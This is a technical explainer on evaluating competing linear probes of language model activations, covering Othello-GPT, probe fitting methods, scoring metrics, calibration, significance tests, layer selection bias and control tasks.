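# Evaluating Linear Probes That Compete to Explain a Language Model's Internal Representations

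## What is a linear probe, and when do two probes compete?

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers a language model computes while processing the text. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) named the technique in work on image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Language researchers had already begun doing much the same with word vectors, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the first such studies to 2015.

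Two concepts are rivals when both fit the same activations. For example, true statements also tend to be probable, so a probe that separates true statements from false ones may have learned to detect probability. The probe's accuracy alone does not show which of the two the model encodes, or whether either affects what the model writes.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. For example, Othello-GPT is a small model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on transcripts of the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Its tokens are the 60 possible moves, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It has 8 layers, and each activation has 512 entries.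 After twenty moves, each layer has produced twenty activations, and a researcher has to choose which of them to probe. Work on sentences usually uses the final token because, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains, each token draws information only from itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position has had access to the whole input.

Write h for the chosen activation. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

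p = σ(w·h + b)

where w·h is a weighted sum of the entries of h, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The weight vector w has as many entries as h and so defines a direction in activation space. Moving h along w raises p, and moving it at right angles to w leaves p as it was. For a property with three values the probe keeps one weight vector per value and converts the three sums into three probabilities.

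### Othello-GPT: black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games, giving it only the moves and not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases. To test whether the activations encoded the state of the board, they trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best accuracy for linear probes was only 79.6%, compared with 73.3% for linear probes on an untrained network and about 53% for always answering "empty". Non-linear probes, which have a hidden layer between the activation and the answer, reached 98.3%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model did represent the board, in an essentially non-linear form.

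In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves in turn, so a disc can also be labelled "mine" or "yours" relative to the current player. Linear probes for "mine, yours or empty" scored between 90.9% and 99.6%, depending on the layer, while those for "black, white or empty" never exceeded 75.0%.

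The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whether the move number is odd or even. Black discs are "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. If we code mine and yours as r = +1 and −1, and odd and even moves as t = +1 and −1, colour is the product r·t. No weighted sum of r and t has the sign of their product in all four cases, but a hidden layer can compute the product, so a non-linear probe can recover colour from a network that stores r and t separately. This also makes the weak linear scores less surprising, since a probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours to the rest at random would score about 53 + 47/2, or 76.5%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) suggests that a network might store r because the legality of a move depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent.

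Both teams then changed the activations and measured the effect on the model's predicted moves. Li and colleagues adjusted activations step by step until the non-linear probe's output showed a different disc on one square. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the model then made 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of a probe's vector at every layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The "mine" vector stands for black on one move and white on the next, so we would expect it to work if the relative reading is correct. They also found that some attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. They took the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

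Later work supports the finding that language models trained on Othello represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered board features without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy.

### How to fit a probe

Fitting a probe means choosing w and b, and the usual method is logistic regression. The researcher collects N activations h_i with labels y_i, equal to 1 where the property holds and 0 where it does not, and minimises

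−(1/N) Σ [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ] + α‖w‖²

The first term is the log-loss, which is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The second term penalizes large weights, and α sets its strength. A common way to find the minimum is gradient descent, where each step adds to w a small multiple of the average of (y_i − p_i)h_i and shrinks w slightly because of the penalty. Examples the probe gets badly wrong affect the step most, while those it already classifies correctly with confidence have little effect. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out for the version without a penalty, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

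The main alternative needs no optimisation. Its direction is the mean activation of the positive examples (μ⁺) minus that of the negative examples (μ⁻), so θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Marks and Tegmark (2023) call this a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth*, but "difference-of-means probe" is the more common name. They argue that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents a concept, even on clean data.

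For example, suppose activations have two entries, truth moves them along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature, such as the sentence's topic, moves them along (1, 1). Topic varies in the same way among true and false statements, so it doesn't affect the difference between their means, and θ correctly points along (1, 0). Logistic regression is fitted to separate true statements from false ones, and the best separation comes from ignoring topic. With enough variation in topic and little or no penalty on the weights, its weight vector turns towards (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1). This direction classifies statements better than θ does but is a less accurate estimate of the truth direction. Adding (1, −1) to an activation is the same as adding (2, 0) and subtracting (1, 1), so intervening along it also changes the topic.

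Difference-of-means and logistic regression are closely related. With unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes, multiplying the difference-of-means direction θ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix of the activations gives the logistic regression direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues for logistic regression, which can separate two classes better when the difference between their means separates them poorly. Measured differences in accuracy are often modest. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression was among the most accurate probes for true and false statements, and difference-of-means did reasonably well. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports small gaps on medical facts, except in one style of writing, where difference-of-means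 did better in all four models, by an average of 0.07 in AUC (a measure of how well a probe ranks positives above negatives).

With either method, the researcher divides the data into three sets. The researcher fits the direction on the training data, uses the validation data to choose other settings, such as the layer and the strength of the penalty, and uses the test data only for the final score. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a logistic probe on 80% of a collection of ordinary sentences and corrupted copies, chose the layer and α on the other 20%, and tested on separate benchmarks of grammatical acceptability. Nanda and colleagues used 3.5 million games for training, 512 for validation and 1,000 for testing. It also matters which units the researcher divides. Li and colleagues assigned pairs of activation and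 square to sets at random, which could put neighbouring positions from one game in different sets. When comparing probes, the researcher should also give each the same range of settings, because a probe that gets the best of thirty layers has an advantage over one confined to a single layer.

### Three kinds of competition

Researchers speak of competing explanations in at least three situations, and the evidence they need differs.

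Labels compete when two concepts are proposed as descriptions of the same activations. Colour and ownership in Othello compete in this way, as do grammaticality and likelihood. "The key to the cabinets are on the table", for example, is ungrammatical but likelier than many correct sentences. To separate the two concepts, Wang and colleagues compared a grammaticality probe with the probability that the model assigns to a sentence, rather than with a second probe. The probe generally did better than sentence probability at telling acceptable from unacceptable sentences, and worse at telling plausible from implausible ones where both were grammatical. Together, these results are stronger evidence than a lead on one benchmark would be, since a probe that only detected likelihood should not have done worse on plausibility.

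Two directions compete when people disagree about which vector in activation space a model relies on to produce a behaviour, though they may agree on the concept. Marks and Tegmark fitted two truth directions to statements about cities in LLaMA-2-13B, one by logistic regression and one by difference of means. Both classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with very similar accuracy. Marks and Tegmark then added each direction to the activations of the false Spanish-word statements and recorded whether the model labelled them "TRUE" or "FALSE". The logistic regression direction moved the model's output 13% of the way to its output for true statements, and the difference-of-means direction moved it 77% of the way.

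The remaining competition is between an internal concept and surface features, which are properties of the text, such as its length or whether it contains a particular word, that can be measured without a model. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-7B's activations for statements about the sizes of numbers clustered by whether the statement contained the word "eighty". *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests whether probes trained on one rule of grammar transfer to others. A probe that had learned only the quirks of its example sentences should fail on other rules. Excluding the tests that used the same rule for training and testing lowered the share of successful probes by only 2 to 4% on average. Probes could still transfer by relying on surface features that several rules share, and the study also tests for these.

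A competing explanation for a probe's success can also be a simple property of the activations themselves. *Fresh in memory* (2025) studies probes that predict whether a model was trained on some material earlier or later. Such a probe might succeed only because recent material produces longer vectors or more confident predictions, so the study retrained its probes on subsets that balanced these statistics between the two groups.

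### Are concepts directions?

All of this assumes that a model represents high-level concepts linearly, as directions in a representation space. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, connect this hypothesis both to reading concepts with probes and to controlling the model by intervention. The Othello result of 2023 was early evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. The phrase has since become common. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

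In their survey, Lee and colleagues are sceptical of how people use the idea. The strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of those features. A causal version, built on pairs such as "king" and "queen", has proofs, but they cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that a claim specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and set a tolerance for error. By that standard, the two Othello papers do not conflict, because with any strict tolerance the linear claim fails for colour and holds for ownership in the same network.

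### Decodable, used, and used rather than a rival

A probe result can support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that a concept is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from activations on held-out data. A decodable concept may play no part in the model's output. Belinkov stresses that researchers train the probe separately, after training the model, so a good score establishes only a correlation between the activations and the concept.

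A stronger claim is that the model uses the concept, so that changing the concept's representation changes the output in the way we would expect from the concept. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between forming a representation and using it. Researchers mainly test this claim with two interventions on the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, and ablation removes a direction or feature from them.

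When two probes compete, the most important claim is that the model uses one concept rather than the other. Showing that an intervention on one concept changes the model's output is not enough, because the intervention may also change the other concept. In Othello-GPT, for example, turning a disc from "yours" to "mine" in a given position also changes its colour, and both descriptions predict the same new legal moves. The case for ownership therefore rests on two other findings: a single vector works even though the colour that counts as "mine" switches every turn, and some attention heads track the two players. Nanda and colleagues compared their vector with no intervention and with the earlier step-by-step method, but they did not report the direct comparison with adding the "black" or "white" vector of a linear colour probe.

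## How should competing probes be scored?

Suppose a probe for truth has an AUC of 0.95 and a probe for obedience to instructions, fitted to the same activations, has an AUC of 0.90. Each AUC measures how well a probe predicts its own labels, and one set of labels may be harder to predict than the other. The truth probe's higher AUC therefore doesn't show that the activations encode truth better than obedience, or that truth is the right description of them.

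Label errors alone can produce such a gap. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose that half the examples are positive, a random 10% of the obedience labels are wrong, and the obedience probe is flawless. If we pair examples labeled positive with examples labeled negative, both labels are right in 81% of pairs, and the probe's ranking matches the labels. Both labels are wrong in 1% of pairs, and the ranking is the reverse of the labels. In the other 18%, both examples belong to the same class, so the ranking matches the labels half the time. The flawless probe therefore has an AUC of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, which is lower than that of a truth probe that makes real mistakes but scores above 0.90 on clean labels.

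The difficulty of probing also varies within a single concept. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probes for the correctness of medical statements had a mean AUC of 0.86 in nephrology and 0.71 in rheumatology. That difference of 0.15 is three times as large as a gap of 0.05 between two different concepts.

### A common target

Researchers should score competing probes against the same target. One suitable target is the model's behaviour, such as whether it called a statement true. The researcher computes each probe's weighted sum, w·h + b, and measures how well it predicts that behaviour on the same held-out prompts. The label that one of the probes was trained on is a poor target because it favours that probe.

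Another option is to score probes only on cases where the two labels disagree, such as false statements that the model was told to assert. In these cases, every positive for obedience is a negative for truth and vice versa, so a probe's AUC for obedience is one minus its AUC for truth. If a supposed truth probe has an AUC of 0.2 for truth here, it has an AUC of 0.8 for obedience, and we should doubt that it tracks truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that this test requires enough disagreements in the data.

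Scoring competing probes on the same target can change the conclusions about both. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares a probe trained on whether a model's final answer was correct with a "value probe" trained on a different label. When both were scored on the same target, the value probe did better, but a simple rule based on length beat both in all 20 runs. Scoring each probe only on its own label could not have revealed either result.

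A probe can also be compared with another kind of measure, such as the model's own confidence. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. They asked how well a difference-of-means probe could predict which attempts at a programming problem would pass the tests, and whether it did better than the model's confidence on the same attempts. They compared passing attempts only with failing attempts at the same problem, so a score could not do well merely by separating easy problems from hard ones. For DiffuCoder-7B, the probe had an AUC of 0.842 and the best confidence measure 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary language model, the probe had 0.677 and confidence 0.703.

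### What accuracy, AUC and log-loss measure

Let a probe give probability p_i to example i, whose label y_i is 1 or 0. Accuracy needs a threshold t, usually 0.5. The probe predicts 1 when p_i ≥ t and 0 otherwise, and

accuracy = (number of correct predictions) / N

AUC needs no threshold. With m positive and n negative examples,

AUC = (1/mn) Σ_i Σ_j Ψ(p_i, p_j)

where i runs over the positives, j runs over the negatives, and Ψ is 1 if p_i > p_j, ½ if they are equal and 0 if p_i < p_j. The formula, as given in *StAR*, a tool for comparing classifiers, is a rescaled Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard measure of whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

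Log-loss, which logistic regression minimises in training, is calculated directly from the probe's probabilities. On held-out data, it is the average of −log c_i, where c_i is the probability the probe gave to the correct label of example i. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The following table applies all three to four examples with labels 1, 1, 0, 0.

| Probe | Probabilities | Accuracy | AUC | Log-loss (nats) |
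|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 100% | 1 | 0.164 |
| B | 0.55, 0.52, 0.48, 0.45 | 100% | 1 | 0.626 |
| A with one confident error | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.99 | 75% | 0.5 | 1.289 |
| A with 3 added to all log-odds | 0.994, 0.988, 0.834, 0.691 | 50% | 1 | 0.747 |
| Constant | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.693 |

Accuracy and AUC are the same for A and B, because both probes put every example on the right side of 0.5 and in the right order. Log-loss is much worse for B, whose probabilities are barely better than a constant 0.5. The third row shows how heavily log-loss penalizes confident errors. The single wrong prediction of 0.99 adds 4.6 nats to the total loss, enough to make the whole probe worse than the constant.

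Accuracy depends on the threshold and on the base rate, which is the share of positives in the data. If 10% of the examples are positive, a probe that labels every example negative is 90% accurate. A badly placed threshold can also make a classifier that ranks examples well score poorly. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) compares activation probes with guard models, which are classifiers trained to flag harmful or rule-breaking text. One guard model, Qwen3Guard, ranked regulatory compliance cases well, with an AUC of 0.908, but its F1 score was only 0.158 at its built-in threshold. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. Refitting the threshold raised the F1 score to about 0.8.

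AUC avoids both problems because it compares positives only with negatives, regardless of how many there are of each. But a probe with a high AUC may still raise many false alarms. Sadhu and colleagues' own probe had an AUC of 0.952, but at the threshold that caught 95% of violations, it also flagged 27.7% of compliant cases. About 77% of its flags would be correct if violations and compliant cases were equally common, but about 3% would be if violations made up only 1% of cases, even though the AUC would be the same.

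Log-loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a probe gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. Suppose that among cases with a given activation a fraction q are positive and the probe gives them all probability p. Its expected log-loss is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

If a label's true probability is q and a probe reports p, the derivative of the expected log loss with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. For q = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.611 nats if the probe reports 0.7 and 0.935 if it reports 0.95. Accuracy is not strictly proper, since both reports lead to the same prediction and the same 70% accuracy. The Brier score, which is the mean of (p_i − y_i)², is also a proper scoring rule, and the squared error on any one example is at most 1, even when the probe is confidently wrong.

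### From log-loss to information

Log-loss also supports a claim about information. The entropy of the labels, H(Y), is the expected log-loss of someone who knows the base rate and nothing else. For balanced labels it is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The mutual information between the activation h and the label Y is the amount by which perfect use of h would reduce this loss:

I(h; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

Here H(Y | h) is the expected log-loss of a predictor that gives the true probability of the label for every activation. Because log-loss is proper, no probe can do better than that predictor. If L is a probe's expected log-loss, then L ≥ H(Y | h), and so

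I(h; Y) ≥ H(Y) − L

*Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) applies this bound to probes and credits it to Barber and Agakov. In the table, the bound would give at least 0.693 − 0.164 = 0.529 nats of information about the label for probe A and at least 0.067 nats for probe B, but four examples are too few for a reliable estimate.

The researcher has to estimate both H(Y) and L from a sample, so the computed H(Y) − L is an estimate of a lower bound and may by chance exceed the true information. Estimating L on the training data would make this much worse, because a probe with thousands of weights can reach a training loss near zero even on random labels. Whether a given log-loss is good also depends on the base rate, which determines H(Y). A log-loss of 0.30 nats is good for balanced labels, but when 10% of labels are positive, the entropy is only 0.325 nats and the gain is 0.025 nats.

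Two rival probes at the same layer read the same activations, h. If they share a target, their scores give two lower bounds on the same quantity, the information h contains about that target. A gap between the bounds is therefore a difference in the probes' scores, not in how much information the activations contain. Reducing h to one weighted sum usually discards information, and each probe's score is also a lower bound on the information that remains. A higher bound is therefore evidence that one direction keeps more of what predicts the target. Zhang and colleagues compare probes at two positions, where the underlying information can differ. In a model that processes images and text, they tested whether a probe could read the model's answer from the state just before it wrote that answer and from an earlier internal state that the model feeds back into itself. For their baseline model,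 the probes were 69.1% and 32.5% accurate, respectively. These accuracies don't convert directly into nats.

A low bound doesn't show that information is missing. Non-linear probes can recover the colour of an Othello disc from the network's activations, but linear probes recover it poorly. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduces predictive V-information, which measures the information that an allowed family of predictors, V, can use. If V contains all linear probes, including the one that ignores h and always gives the base rate, the measure is H(Y) minus the lowest expected log-loss any of them can reach. With no restriction on V, it becomes ordinary mutual information. The paper's example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with an opponent's plans but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. *Bridging Functional and Representational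 Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a property in a highly non-linear form. Comparing linear probes therefore compares only linearly usable information, and a researcher who wants to claim more has to try other families of predictors.

### Calibration and shifts in the data

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that 80% of the examples given a probability of 0.8 are positive. A change in the kind of text can destroy calibration without affecting ranking. If every activation in a new domain moves by the same vector δ, every score w·h + b moves by w·δ, which preserves the order of the scores but makes all the probabilities wrong. In the fourth row of the table, where w·δ = 3, the AUC is still 1, but the probe classifies every example as positive and has a higher log-loss than a constant prediction of 0.5.

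Sadhu and colleagues measured this across 20 regulatory domains in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. When they applied a probe from one domain to another, its mean AUC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.023 to 0.156. ECE sorts predictions into bins by probability and averages, over the bins, the gap between the mean prediction and the actual share of positives. In practice, a threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain produced a median false positive rate of 7% in other domains, and 26 to 31% in the worst twentieth of cases.

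To find out whether a shift has damaged ranking or only calibration, the researcher can refit a slope and an intercept. This method, Platt scaling, replaces each probability p with

σ(a·log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

and chooses a and b to minimise log-loss on labelled data. As *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) notes, scores that are already calibrated pass through unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0. An intercept far from zero points to a uniform shift or a new base rate. A slope below 1 means the probe was overconfident, and a slope above 1 means it was too cautious. For any positive slope the order of the scores stays the same, so Platt scaling cannot change AUC, a point that *CaliPPer* (2026) makes about predictions in biology. If log-loss returns to its old level after refitting, the fault was in the calibration. Whatever loss remains comes from the ranking,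 or from a distortion that a slope and an intercept can't describe.

For example, multiplying the log-odds of probe B in the table by 12 reduces its log-loss from 0.626 to 0.205 without changing how it ranks the examples. Most of probe A's apparent lead therefore came from the scale of the log-odds, which often depends only on the strength of the penalty on the weights. Rival probes need the same refitting before anyone compares their log-losses. This is especially important when the target is the model's behaviour, because a truth probe's output is at best the probability that a statement is true, which need not equal the probability that the model will assert it.

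The data used for refitting must be separate from the data used for the final score. When labels are scarce, cross-fitting achieves this. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* divides its examples into ten parts and rescales each part with a slope and intercept fitted on the other nine.

In the medical study, Platt scaling reduced the mean ECE of the raw probes from 0.341 to 0.135. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the sample of about 100 statements. Almost all of the study's probes stayed above 0.05, the usual limit for good calibration. However, small samples inflate ECE. If 100 predictions fall evenly into ten bins, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated probe an ECE of about 0.1, so the probes may have been better calibrated than they looked. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026),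 on language models that grade other models' answers, relies mainly on log-loss and the Brier score and treats ECE as secondary, partly because a constant prediction equal to the base rate has almost no calibration error even though it does not distinguish between cases.

A shift leaves AUC unchanged only if it applies to the whole test set. The first and fourth rows of the table each have an AUC of 1, but pooling their examples lowers it to 0.94 because one shifted negative outranks an unshifted positive. When the data come from several domains, it is safer to compute AUC within each domain and average the results, much as Miglani and colleagues did with programming problems.

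### How certain is the difference?

If two probes have AUCs of 0.85 and 0.82 on the same test set, the natural next step is to compute a confidence interval for each and see whether they overlap. This wastes information. An unusually hard example tends to lower both scores, so the errors in the two AUCs are correlated, and the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

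Suppose each AUC has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors were independent, the difference of 0.03 would have a standard error of 0.028 and could easily be due to chance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.013, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.055. The 95% intervals for the two separate AUCs overlap in both cases. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* explains how the same correlation determines the number of cases a study needs.

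DeLong's test estimates this variance directly. For each positive example, compute the share of negatives that it outranks under probe A, and subtract the same share under probe B. Call the result d_i. For each negative example, compute the share of positives that outrank it under each probe, and call the difference e_j. The average of either set is the difference in AUC, and its squared standard error is

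SE² = Var(d_i)/m + Var(e_j)/n

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z-score, which *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes as approximately normal in large samples. The paired comparison requires both probes to score the same examples. *Pinocchio* (2026), which compares ways to estimate a language model's uncertainty, used DeLong's test on methods that shared 1,953 test examples and left out two methods run on a smaller subset.

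*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* stresses that the test treats both models as fixed after training and the test cases as independent draws from the population. It therefore doesn't account for how the results would vary if the probes were retrained on other data. Also, when one model is the other plus an extra term, a real gain in information can produce only a small difference in AUC.

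Probing studies break the independence assumption more often than any other. A researcher may produce 1,000 prompts by inserting 100 facts into 10 sentence templates, and prompts that share a template or a fact tend to succeed or fail together. The solution is a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of prompts. In each repetition, the researcher draws ten templates at random with replacement, keeps every prompt from each one, and counts a template twice if it is drawn twice. The researcher then computes both AUCs and their difference. After about 2,000 repetitions, the default in the software package *pROC*, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. A researcher concerned about shared topics or facts would resample those instead. The medical study resampled facts, which kept the correct and incorrect answers to each question together.

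Bootstrap intervals are easy to get wrong. Miglani and colleagues report that their bootstrap merged repeated draws of a problem into one, which makes its intervals invalid, so they compare only the point estimates. The DiffuCoder comparison uses only 19 problems, so the difference between 0.842 and 0.838 is no evidence that either score is better.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how much the wording of the prompts can matter. The usual probe for whether a model represents that someone is testing it is a difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each framing and combined them in all 36 ways around identical task texts. Two directions from the same pair of framings, fitted on different halves of the texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical directions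 and 0 means right angles. For different pairs of framings, it was 0.37.

The scores also varied with the framings. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Noël estimated the reliability of ranking the models with one framing at 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Four models are too few to estimate these values precisely, and his tests on two other model families gave different magnitudes, though framing again mattered more than items. For rival probes, a bootstrap over test prompts therefore measures uncertainty only for the particular directions the researcher fitted. A claim about two concepts in general also requires several training templates for each concept, with the probes refitted every time.

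### The best of many layers

Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and report the best one, but the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. If all 30 layers of a model have a true AUC of 0.80 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest estimate will average about 0.86. Neighbouring layers have similar activations and share the same test examples, so their errors are correlated and the real bias is smaller, but it can still exceed the gap between two competing probes. Miglani and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their layer by the same scores they reported. The medical study also reports the best layer on each test set, but a median of 8 layers were about as good as the best, which suggests that the choice made little difference to its main results.

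Testing a probe on data that weren't used to choose it prevents a lucky choice from inflating its score. Sadhu and colleagues used 40% of the examples in each domain to fit the direction, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the threshold and the last 20% for the final test. If there are too few examples to split this way, nested cross-validation can reuse them while keeping selection separate from testing. An outer loop holds out one part of the data at a time. An inner loop uses cross-validation on the rest to compare layers and other settings, and the best combination is then scored once on the held-out part. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that the resulting score applies to the whole procedure, including the selection of settings, and that nested cross-validation won't help if related examples fall on both sides of the outer split.

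There is limited evidence that the bias is small. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared nested and ordinary cross-validation for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC 0.005 higher for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower for GPT-2-Large. But the ordinary version used a fixed setting of eight dimensions rather than the best of those tried, so we can infer little from the comparison about the effect of reporting the best of thirty layers.

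Choosing a layer can raise a random direction's test AUC above 0.5, even when the choice uses separate data. When Sadhu and colleagues put random directions through their full procedure, including the choice among 17 layers on validation data, the mean test AUC was 0.71. Where two classes differ strongly, a random direction will usually separate them slightly, in the right order at some layers and the wrong order at others. The selection step picks a layer where the order is right, and the order tends to stay right on the test data. Their probe's AUC of 0.952 should therefore be compared with 0.71. In the same check on published methods for truthfulness and sentiment, random directions scored between 0.50 and 0.65, so the size of the effect depends on the data.

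It is simpler to select both probes from the same layers and settings, using the same validation data, than to subtract each probe's own baseline and rank them by the difference. Sadhu and colleagues advise against the subtraction because a probe selected by searching 17 layers and a probe selected without a layer search have different baselines, and a larger gain over a lower baseline doesn't mean the method is better. If the researcher also uses a permutation test, which repeats the analysis with shuffled labels, each repetition has to include the selection. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), a study of predictions about people over time, including the selection raised the mean score under shuffled labels by 0.044.

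Which layer is best is even less certain than how well it scores. Noël found that resampling the test items moved the peak across 26% of the layers in the median case and 83% in the worst, because many layers scored almost equally well. A report that one concept peaks at layer 12 and its rival at layer 20 needs an interval for each peak layer to support a claim about where the model represents them.

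### Which score answers which question

AUC and recalibrated log-loss can favour different probes. One probe may rank examples in the middle of the range better while the other makes fewer extreme errors, and both results are valid. Researchers should choose the metric that suits their question before seeing the scores.

| Question about two rivals with a common target | Score to compare |
|---|---|
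| Which probe ranks cases better? | AUC, with a paired interval that resamples templates or topics |
| Which makes fewer mistakes in a particular use? | Accuracy, or the rates of missed cases and false alarms, at a threshold set on separate data and with the base rate expected in use |
| Which gives probabilities that people can take at face value? | Log-loss without refitting, together with the calibration slope and intercept |
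| Which score carries more linearly usable information about the target? | Label entropy minus held-out log-loss, after refitting slope and intercept for both |
| Did new data damage the ranking or only the calibration? | AUC within each domain, and log-loss before and after refitting |
| Which of two labels does a probe follow? | AUC on the cases where the labels disagree |

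## What does a high score from one probe show?

Comparing two probes only makes sense if each reads something from the model's activations. A probe can instead score well because it has memorised its training examples, or because the labels are easy to guess from the words in the prompts. Researchers therefore test each probe on its own before comparing it with another.

### Why training accuracy shows nothing

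Suppose a researcher has n activations with d entries each and labels them at random. If n is at most d + 1 and the activations are in general position, some linear classifier fits every label. General position here means that, after we append a 1 to each activation, none of the resulting vectors is a weighted sum of the others. To see why a perfect fit exists, stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix H, combine w and b into a single vector v, and let z list the targets, +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Then

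Hv = z

is a system of n equations in d + 1 unknowns. The rows of H are linearly independent, so the system has a solution for every z, and this solution gives w·h + b the right sign for every example.

Activations in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 entries. With 500 prompts, a linear probe can fit any of the 2^500 possible labellings, so it can reach 100% training accuracy whether the labels record truth, obedience or coin tosses. This is guaranteed for up to 4,097 prompts. At twice that number, 8,194, a linear probe can still perfectly fit half of all possible labellings.

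Testing on held-out data solves part of the problem, since a probe fitted to coin tosses will correctly predict only about half of new tosses. However, the same word or fact may occur in both the training and test data. The probe can then reuse a memorised answer and score highly on the test without having learned anything general.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this kind of memorisation. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the part of speech of each word, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it for every occurrence of that word. If "cat" was assigned "adjective", it had that label in every sentence of both the training and test data. A probe can learn such labels only by identifying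 the word and memorising its label. The best possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus whatever guessing achieves on the rest.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels. Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first layer included the following.

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity (points) |
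|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with a hidden layer is much better at memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and 12.2 points on the control labels. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably help. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers, because the result depends on the probe's abilities as well as on the representations.

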